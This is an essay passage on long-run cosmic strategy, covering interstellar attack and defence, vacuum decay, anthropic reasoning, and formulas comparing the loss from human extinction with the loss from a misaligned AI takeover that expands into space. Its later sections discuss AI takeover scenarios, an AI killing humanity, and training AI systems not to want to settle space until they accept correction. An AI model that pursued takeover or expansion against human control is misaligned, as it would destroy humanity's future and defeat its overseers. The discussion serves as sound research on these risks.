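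A better objection is that the two sides may not be equal, since a neighbour might hold a thousand galaxies. The defender can easily offset this against lasers, because the area where a habitat might be grows with the square of its change in speed. To offset a thousand times the power, the habitat only has to change its speed by 32 times as much, or about 3 kilometres a second. Numbers are a bigger problem with projectiles, because the defender has to stop each one. Launching a billion-kilogram projectile takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in a third of a second, so a much larger attacker might send more than the defences could handle.

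### Intruders, unknown weapons and determined enemies

New physics could overturn all of this. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* points out that nobody could detect an attack that travelled faster than light.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that attackers win in the end even without such travel, though Stone calls this a minority view. One reason is that a probe that got through could copy itself, study the defences and redesign its weapons to beat them. Wiblin agrees that this would be the ideal attack, because machines already inside the galaxy can aim with much more recent information. If a defence stops all but one in a million intruders and the attacker sends a billion, 1,000 get through.

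The intruders would arrive at a disadvantage, though, because the defender would already have machines everywhere and would have claimed most of the useful material. If both sides have reached the limits of technology, the intruders can't invent anything the defender doesn't know about. They would need places where nobody was watching, so they would be most dangerous after a long bombardment.

Stone's other main worry is *vacuum decay*. Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. If someone triggered a drop to a lower one, a destructive bubble would spread at about the speed of light, with no warning and no known defence. Stone puts the chance that this is physically possible at 50 percent and points out that with enough independent actors, someone will eventually do it. If each of a million star systems had a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering it each year, the chance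 of it happening within 1,000 years would be 63 percent.

One commenter on Stone's post replies that we can describe a lower-energy state without being able to create it, just as we can describe a black hole too massive for anyone to build. Another thinks nothing could destroy a galaxy-wide civilisation unless current physics is deeply wrong. A third suggests that settlements flying apart at nearly the speed of light would be safe. A bubble expanding at light speed would eventually catch them, though, unless they were so far apart that the expansion of space kept it from reaching them. Because of this limit, Sandberg calls vacuum decay "only a local problem". Vacuum decay also gives nobody any territory, so it matters as a means of destruction or blackmail but not of conquest.

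Some attackers might not care how much they lose in a war. Sandberg imagines a civilisation devoted to reducing suffering that wants to take resources from a neighbour it thinks is causing pain. Wiblin replies that such an attacker could probably get what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating, and that a war might bring in other civilisations against it. An attacker that wanted only destruction could keep hitting stars and planets for as long as it liked. Its neighbour might keep the galaxy but would have to stay dispersed and give up the convenience of building around stars.

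### Earth as a target

None of these defences is available to us yet. An attacker could predict the position of the Earth, or of a Dyson swarm around the Sun, far into the future. An established neighbour could probably destroy us before we launched anything, so to keep a galaxy, a civilisation has to spread out before anyone stops it, as well as live there first. Stone notes that probes already spread through a galaxy could wipe out each new civilisation before it became a threat.

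Wiblin infers from our survival that there is probably no such neighbour nearby, or at least none that wants to eliminate competitors. This argument, already made against the dark forest, also applies to neighbouring galaxies, because an array of telescopes in Andromeda about 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun could make out details a kilometre wide on Earth. He also thinks an attack in the next 1,000 years is unlikely, since none has come in the past billion years. Within those 1,000 years, he expects we could have backups on random orbits around the solar system.

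But nobody on a destroyed planet is around to draw the opposite conclusion. How much this matters depends on what we are unsure about. Suppose half of all regions have a hostile neighbour that lets only one inhabited planet in 100 survive long enough to produce astronomers, while every inhabited planet elsewhere survives. Of every 101 civilisations that ask the question, 100 live in safe regions, so Wiblin's inference works here.

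Suppose it is equally likely that every region has a hostile neighbour or that none does. In both cases, everyone who asks the question has survived. Under self-sampling, with surviving civilisations as the reference class, the odds stay even. Under self-indication, the chance of a hostile universe falls to about 1 percent, because such a universe contains far fewer observers like us. The quiet billion years are also weaker evidence about the future than they seem, because observers could arise only on planets that had them.

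We can infer even less from our survival about neighbours that ignore microbes and attack only technology. Our first strong radio signals left about 100 years ago. A neighbour that reacted to them would have to be within 50 light years for its beam to have arrived by now, and within 550 light years for it to arrive in the next 1,000 years. Observers in Andromeda still see the Earth as it was before our species evolved, and a beam they fired on seeing today's cities would arrive five million years from now. These delays support Wiblin's low estimate for the next 1,000 years, unless somebody has already placed watchers or weapons much closer.

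### When two civilisations meet

If defence is stronger than attack, Wiblin expects each galaxy to stay with whoever settled it first. Even an AI that wanted only paper clips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy than by invading others. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Alien Civilizations, UFOs, and the Future of Humanity*, Hanson imagines expanding civilisations staying in contact for the next 100 billion years after they meet.

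Neighbours could agree on a border even if one of them would probably win a war. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of beating B and taking everything, but fighting would destroy a fifth of it. A can then expect 48 percent of the original total from war, and B can expect 32 percent. Both do better under any peaceful division that gives A between 48 and 68 percent. They could still fail to agree if they judged their chances differently or couldn't trust each other to keep the bargain.

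Distance makes this harder. Sandberg told Wiblin that one side of a very large civilisation might not learn about a deal the other side had made with aliens until a billion years later, and could have made a different deal in the meantime. This is another reason for settlers to agree on rules before they leave home.

Most trade would probably be in information, because accelerating a kilogram to half the speed of light takes about 15 percent of the energy contained in its mass. Each side could also promise to use some of its own territory in ways the other valued. Forethought says civilisations might trade or give away whole star systems, but expects the first allocation to strongly influence the final one. Two civilisations might also replace their separate goals with a weighted mixture of both, which would leave them little to fight about, but each would need a way to check that the other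 had really changed.

Defenders could also threaten to retaliate, and Wiblin recommends keeping hidden weapons to strike back with. But a beam fired in reply to a surprise attack from Andromeda would arrive five million years after the attack began, giving the attacker all that time to disperse. Retaliation might therefore deter careless attackers much better than careful ones. A threat could still be effective without anyone firing, since a civilisation that took it seriously would have to accept the disadvantages of staying dispersed.

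### If attack is cheaper than defence

If seizing a galaxy took fewer resources than holding it, Finnveden's figures would show who reaches each galaxy first but not who ends up with it. Stronger neighbours could take the territory that settlers had developed. Everyone would have reason to strike young civilisations before they could disperse, and to stay hidden themselves, much as in the dark forest hypothesis. A head start would still help a civilisation grow strong, but it wouldn't guarantee that it could keep any particular territory.

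Settlements from Earth would also endanger one another. Stone therefore wants no interstellar settlement until a system of government can travel with the settlers, detect every way to cause a galaxy-wide disaster and stop anyone from using it. Stone thinks this might require a superintelligence. If it does, slow ships could leave before anyone had built one, though faster ships might later catch up with them. According to a reply to Stone, people will probably solve the problem by sending AI monitors along to enforce the law.

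The philosopher Émile Torres goes further and doubts that we should expand at all. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) explains that Bostrom's rule is to maximise the chance of an acceptable future, while Torres prefers a maximin rule, which favours the choice with the least bad worst case. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls Torres's picture of conflict in space largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a good future there. The maximin rule doesn't clearly favour staying at home, because if hostile expanders exist and attacking takes few resources, a civilisation on one planet is their easiest target.

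## How much would be lost if others expanded first

If whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it, we permanently lose whatever others take before we arrive. The severity of that loss depends on what they do with it. A galaxy of flourishing aliens might be worth as much as one settled from Earth, while a galaxy full of machinery that feels nothing might be worth no more than an empty one.

To compare the possibilities, let 1 stand for the value that people from Earth would create with the resources they could get. Now suppose they die out before anyone leaves. Let s be the share of those resources that other civilisations would take instead, and v the value they would create with each unit, relative to ours. Others then make up for s·v of the loss, so extinction costs

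1 − s·v.

| Value others create per unit (v) | Nobody takes our share (s = 0) | s = 0.64 | s = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.32 | 1.42 |

A negative v means that others would do harm, for example by creating minds that suffer. Finnveden's estimate that Earth would get only about 5 percent of the space it could reach doesn't affect the comparison, because it shrinks every outcome in the table by the same proportion.

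The formula covers only the distant future. Extinction would also kill everyone alive, which is reason enough to prevent it no matter how many aliens there are.

It also treats twice the territory as twice as valuable, which the philosopher William MacAskill doubts. In a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, he imagined a large, very happy society that never leaves the solar system and ends in about five billion years. If value were proportional to resources, this society would achieve less than one part in 10²² of the possible value, because some 10²² stars are in reach. MacAskill finds this hard to believe, though he thinks the alternatives have serious problems too. If value has an upper limit, he suspects that such a society would already have achieved more than half of it. In that case, even if aliens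 took all the other stars, less than half of the possible value would be lost.

### How much of our share others would take

In 2025 Maxime Riché published a sequence of forum posts about two hypotheses. The first is that other civilisations would take most of our resources if we never expanded (s is close to 1). The second is that they would create about as much value with those resources as we would (v is close to 1). If both are true, our extinction would do little damage to the distant future.

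Riché took his values of s from existing models. His cautious estimate is Finnveden's figure of 64 percent. His best guess comes from Cook's graphs, which show, for different possible universes, how much of our share nobody else would take. Reading a graph by eye, he put the average at about 18 percent. Measuring the areas by counting pixels gave him 16 percent, so s is 0.84.

Averaging over possible universes requires a decision about how much each one counts. For each universe, let P be its probability, W the importance of our choice there, and M the share of our resources that would stay empty without us. Then

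s = 1 − Σ(P·W·M) / Σ(P·W).

An invented example with two equally likely universes shows how much depends on W:

| | Empty universe | Crowded universe |
|---|---|---|
| Resources we would get | 1 | 0.02 |
| Share of them that would stay empty without us (M) | 100% | 5% |
| Exact copies of us, including ourselves | 1 | 1,000 |

If we consider only what our own choice causes, W is the resources we would get. The empty universe then counts 50 times as much as the crowded one, and s is about 2 percent. Under evidential decision theory, our choice is also evidence of what our exact copies choose, so W is our resources multiplied by the number of copies. The crowded universe then counts 20 times as much as the empty one, and s is about 90 percent.

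Riché's estimates differ in the same way. Under causal reasoning, he puts s below 1 percent with Finnveden's assumptions and below 50 percent with Cook's, and concludes that we can probably ignore the first hypothesis. The 84 percent figure requires evidential reasoning, but only the weakest form, in which our choices are correlated with those of our exact copies and no one else.

A causal decision theorist could reach the same figure by accepting the self-indication assumption, because the copies then enter the formula through P instead of W. The high estimate therefore needs either evidential decision theory or the self-indication assumption, both of which are disputed.

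Riché also suggests that people who are unsure which of the two theories is right should act on the evidential one, because the copies are so numerous that they dominate the calculation. He admits that this isn't fully rigorous. With a billion copies, even a one-in-a-million credence in evidential decision theory would determine what to do, which seems a good reason to distrust the method.

More uncertainty about how common civilisations are tends to raise s, because a wider range includes more crowded universes, which count for most. The delay before others arrive lowers s, because they might reach some of our galaxies as much as 40 billion years later than we would, after many of the stars had burned out. Riché guesses that this would waste about 6 percent of the resources on average, which would reduce an s of 84 percent to 79 percent.

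Earth might also produce another civilisation. Riché cites estimates that the planet will stay habitable for one to two billion years, and even a wait of 100 million years for a successor would lose little territory. A successor matters most when nobody else is within reach. If it would do as much good as we would and has a 20 percent chance of appearing, the loss from extinction falls from 1 to 0.80 when s is 0, but only from 0.16 to 0.13 when s is 0.84 and v is 1. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who took part in Tremlett's symposium, thinks the chance of a successor may be very small, because evolution may rarely produce a species whose technology builds up over generations.

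### Whether others would do as much good

In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, Riché argues that other expanding civilisations would create value similar to ours. The argument starts from the *mediocrity principle*, under which we should assume that we are typical of expanding civilisations unless we have information that sets us apart. Because we know very little about how a civilisation's origins affect what it does billions of years later, Riché thinks only strong evidence that humans are unusual should change this assumption much.

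He guesses that v is between 0.95 and 0.99, but uses 0.9 to be careful. With an s of 0.84, extinction would then remove about a quarter of the value of our future. He gives an 80 percent chance that v lies between 0.25 and 2.

With a range that wide, it matters how we take the average. If aliens were equally likely to do twice as much good as we would or half as much, the average ratio would be 1.25, and they would seem better than us. But aliens who did the same calculation about us would conclude that we were better than them. To avoid this contradiction, v has to be the average value they would create divided by the average value we would create.

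Evolution and competition might also make civilisations alike. Riché argues that a small group may determine most of what a civilisation does in space. On Earth, that group might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or the top 10,000. If such people reach their positions by winning similar contests in every civilisation, differences between species may matter less than they seem to.

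Jim Buhler writes in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* that simple reasoning can rule out many of the values that expanding aliens might have. One reason is that aliens content with a single planet never fill a galaxy, so those that do must want to expand or have goals that require a lot of resources. He thinks their values are no harder to study than their spread, but he knew of nobody studying them. A reader replied that a future superintelligence would be better at predicting alien values than we are. That is probably true, but we have to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction before we have one.

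Our own descendants would face the same selection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, discuss the worry that competition will eventually eliminate concern for others. They cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that selection favours patience more than selfishness, because altruists who plan far ahead will also gather resources and protect themselves. Carl Shulman adds that such altruists would be only slightly worse at expanding than agents who cared only about expanding. But Brian Tomasik points out that humane values have only mild control over the world even now. If he is right, v may be close to 1 because our future would be about as bleak as anyone else's.

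Moral reflection may also make civilisations' values more alike. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare the preferences of future agents with those we would have after thinking about morality for a very long time. They think the two could match, be unrelated or be exact opposites, but expect opposites to be rare because there are vastly more ways for preferences to be unrelated. Their argument is about our descendants, but it also applies to aliens. It makes a strongly negative v less likely without making v high, because aliens with unrelated goals might create nothing we value. Such aliens could also do great harm by accident, as people did when they built factory farms to get cheap meat and animals suffered as a side effect.

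Others think only a narrow range of possible futures would be good. Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, expects a spacefaring civilisation from Earth to achieve about 0.0001 percent of the possible value by default. He thinks our descendants will use nearly all the energy they can reach, but mostly on copies of themselves or on digital workers, which he considers inefficient ways to create value.

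This pessimism alone doesn't lower v. Suppose only futures that hit the target have value. If our descendants have a 10 percent chance of hitting it and aliens have a 1 percent chance, v is 0.1 and the loss from extinction is 0.92. If both have a one-in-a-million chance, v is 1, however fragile value is. People who expect aliens to do worse therefore need a reason to think being human improves the odds.

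One possible reason is that there may be no moral facts for everyone to discover. We would then judge the future by our own values, which other people are more likely to share than aliens are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly say that our considered preferences probably depend on human culture and the structure of the human brain. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who rejects objective moral facts, still expects most societies to agree that unnecessary suffering is worth preventing when doing so takes few resources. But he expects lasting disagreement about much else, including which beings are conscious. Aliens might therefore avoid the worst outcomes but create little of what we value most.

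Someone with very specific values may think a future controlled by other humans is almost as bad as one controlled by aliens. John thinks hardly anyone shares his exact values. When MacAskill pressed him, he allowed that if careful thinkers tend to converge, people with values close to his might control about 1 part in 600 of future resources, far more than one in a million. But careful thinking might also lead aliens to the same values.

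A commenter who works in astrobiology objected that aliens might behave much as we do without being conscious, and that we know too little to include them in moral calculations. Another commenter replied that ignorance doesn't justify setting their contribution to zero. I agree, because leaving aliens out assumes that s·v is zero, which is also a guess.

### MacAskill's objection

When Riché presented the mediocrity principle at the symposium, MacAskill had some sympathy with it but pointed out that it is hard to apply strictly if we can change how well our own civilisation turns out. Suppose our civilisation's future is worth V, and a great collective effort could raise that to V+. It isn't obvious why the typical alien civilisation should be worth V rather than V+. He thought we should compare our prospects with those of a civilisation drawn at random, and that we could reasonably conclude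 that ours were quite a bit better or worse.

Riché replied that the problem is small as long as our actions change the expected value by less than about 1 percent. It could become serious for someone with much more control, such as the people choosing the values of the first superintelligence.

That is a fair answer for a single donor, whose money can hardly affect the average future, but it works less well for civilisation as a whole. If we have a 60 percent chance of aligning superintelligence and a typical civilisation has 40 percent, and only aligned futures have value, v is 0.67 and the loss from extinction is 0.44. With the chances reversed, v is 1.5 and 1 − s·v is −0.26, so others would do more good with our share than we would. Yet a civilisation could improve its odds from 40 to 60 percent through better research and laws. Roughly knowing how our efforts compare with the typical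 civilisation's would therefore matter more than a more precise estimate of s, but we have no other civilisation to compare ourselves with.

### Worse replacements

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that settlement by others would probably be worse than settlement from Earth, whether the latter is good or bad, because other settlers are less likely to share our values. They illustrate this with two people, Ana and Chris. Ana expects space settlement by humans to do more harm than good, so she should expect settlement by aliens to do even more harm, which gives her a reason to want humanity to survive. Chris expects human settlement to be good. The possibility of alien settlement should make him value humanity's survival more if aliens would do harm, but less if they would do good, though not as much as humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the possibility of other settlers should change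 Ana's mind more than Chris's.

The formula needs a small change for Ana, because it sets the value of our own future at 1. Let H be the value of our share if humans settle it, and A its value if others settle all of it. Survival is then worth H − s·A.

| | Human settlement (H) | Settlement by others (A) | Value of survival when s is 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, with much worse aliens | −1 | −2 | 0.68 |
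| Ana, with slightly worse aliens | −1 | −1.1 | −0.08 |
| Chris, with harmful aliens | 1 | −0.5 | 1.42 |
| Chris, with less good aliens | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

Aliens would take only 84 percent of our share, so they would have to be at least 19 percent worse than humans before Ana would want humanity to survive for this reason. If they took 64 percent, they would have to be 56 percent worse.

It also isn't clear that Ana should expect aliens to be worse. She may be pessimistic because she fears humans will spread minds that can suffer, such as farm animals or digital workers. Aliens who filled space with unfeeling machines would share fewer of our values but cause less of the suffering she worries about. Buhler notes that in 2021 Anthony DiGiovanni argued against Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim. I think the claim is strongest for people who mainly value the good things humans might create, and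 much weaker for those who mainly want to prevent suffering.

Aliens also matter differently to people who think that creating happy lives doesn't in itself make the world better. St Jules holds this view, and cares more about the wellbeing of those who will exist anyway. MacAskill replied that almost anything we do changes which people are born on Earth later, so we can hardly benefit particular future people. But our choices today don't affect which distant aliens will exist, so leaving resources for them could benefit particular individuals. This gives St Jules a reason to count what they would gain from our absence.

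### When a misaligned AI does the expanding

Extinction leaves our share of the universe free for others. A misaligned AI that took over and expanded would keep them out, at least if it could defend what it settled. Others would then recover nothing, so the takeover costs

1 − m,

where m is the value of what the AI builds, relative to what people from Earth would have built with the same resources. The takeover is worse than extinction exactly when m is less than s·v. These are the losses when s is 0.84:

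| Value others create (v) | Value the AI creates (m) | Loss from extinction | Loss from AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.42 | 1 |

In the first row, preventing a takeover is more than six times as valuable as preventing extinction. In this calculation, the existence of good aliens raises the relative priority of alignment by making extinction less bad, without making a takeover any worse.

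John asked Riché whether letting a misaligned AI loose was much the same as letting aliens take over. Riché answered that aliens, like us, have some chance of aligning their AI, while with a misaligned AI that chance is already gone. I find this convincing, because we have to average over the cases where an unknown alien civilisation succeeds at alignment and those where it fails.

Aliens who might lose control of their AI should also count for less than an aligned future from Earth. Riché takes this into account in a simple model where an aligned civilisation is worth 1 and a misaligned AI creates nothing of value. In his optimistic case, humanity has an even chance of solving alignment. If it fails, the AI expands half the time, and otherwise nothing from Earth ever does. So something expands in 75 percent of cases, and two-thirds of the time it is aligned. Riché assumes that if nothing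 from Earth expanded, aliens would recover three-quarters of that average value. He then calculates how much value comes from the same amount of probability shifted by different kinds of work:

| Purpose of the work | If aliens recover nothing | If aliens recover three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Make it likelier that Earth expands at all | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Make whatever expands likelier to be aligned | 1 | 1 |
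| Stop a misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 0.5 |

Probabilities near 0 or 1 are probably harder to change. When Riché allows for this, the value of preventing extinction falls from 56 percent to 14 percent of the value of alignment work.

The last row of the table suggests an unusual kind of safety work. Developers might train early AI systems to have no wish to settle space, and remove that restriction once they were sure the systems would accept correction. If alignment failed, aliens could still use the galaxies. This would achieve little if alignment were nearly impossible for everyone. In Riché's pessimistic case, where the chance of success is 1 percent, preventing a misaligned AI from settling space is worth only 0.015 in the same units, because the aliens' future would probably be worthless too.

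In some other cases, the comparison doesn't favour alignment. If aliens would do nothing good with our share, or if nobody else is in range, the loss from extinction is at least as large as the loss from a takeover by an AI that creates nothing of value. If the AI destroys humanity and then fails, its takeover is another form of extinction. Riché thinks this could happen, since killing everyone may take less ability than surviving without them. If an AI that created nothing of value had an even chance of expanding after a takeover, the expected loss would be halfway between 1 and 0.16, or 0.58.

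The value of m is also uncertain. MacAskill thinks an AI takeover is at least 80 percent likely to lead to many conscious AIs. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI, instead expects a single system with no consciousness and nothing resembling human values. Consciousness could make m positive or negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that a misaligned AI might create huge numbers of digital minds to do its work, and not care whether they suffered.

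Where the next dollar should go depends on how much it costs to reduce each risk, as well as on the size of the losses. If cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point costs a tenth as much as cutting the risk of takeover by one point, extinction remains the better target in the first row of the table of losses. MacAskill suggested that aliens could reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, and Riché agreed, unless we learn that the universe is more crowded than he estimates. A tenfold reduction would require an s·v of 0.9.

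Riché also tentatively suggests that some safety work could backfire. Measures that stop a weak misaligned AI from destroying us might give a stronger one time to appear, and the stronger one would be better able to expand. He thinks this is unlikely to make such work harmful overall. One reason is that surviving the weak AI also gives people more time to solve alignment.

### What counts as extinction

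The symposium was part of *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants considered whether extra work should go to reducing the chance that intelligent life from Earth goes extinct or to improving the futures in which it survives. That life need not be human.

MacAskill pointed out that most work on AI alignment then counts as improving the future, because an AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would be intelligent life from Earth. Tremlett replied that he had meant a world with only unconscious AI to count as extinction. Under the formulas above, that outcome needs to be treated separately from a pandemic that kills everyone, after which others may recover most of the lost value. If unconscious machines spread, others recover nothing and the loss is 1.

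The participants' estimates partly reflect these definitions. One participant put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1 percent, because AI would probably survive an AI catastrophe. MacAskill gave a roughly 1 to 5 percent chance of passing a point after which no technological species would ever evolve on Earth again. Colbourn thought that without a global ban, there was about a 90 percent chance that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out life on Earth. Under the definitions used here, however, his scenario counts as a takeover if the superintelligence goes on to expand.

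MacAskill also thought that people or AI systems were more likely to lock in the long-term future this century than to cause extinction. They might lock it in through institutions that AI enforces, or by settling star systems that nobody can later take from them. Mogensen thought extinction was at least as likely. He also argued that efforts to improve values or institutions may fade over time, whereas extinction is permanent. If so, extinction might deserve more attention even if it would be the smaller loss, because we would have little lasting power to prevent the larger one.

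### If every civilisation relied on the others

A reader of *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* suggested that every civilisation should act as if it were the first, because none can be sure that it isn't, and the one that is first has nobody to replace it. Buhler agreed that this was relevant but worried that it could encourage conflict when civilisations met.

Riché expects s to exceed 84 percent if our choices are correlated with those of everyone who shapes an expanding civilisation, because crowded universes would then count for even more. But that correlation would also make it a problem to rely on a high s. If we neglect extinction because others will take our place, our neglect is evidence that they are neglecting it for the same reason.

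How much this matters depends on how many neighbours we have. Suppose each potential neighbour has an independent 50 percent chance of expanding, and neglect lowers this to 5 percent. With 100 neighbours, the chance that none expands is still under 1 percent. With three, it rises from about 13 percent to 86 percent.
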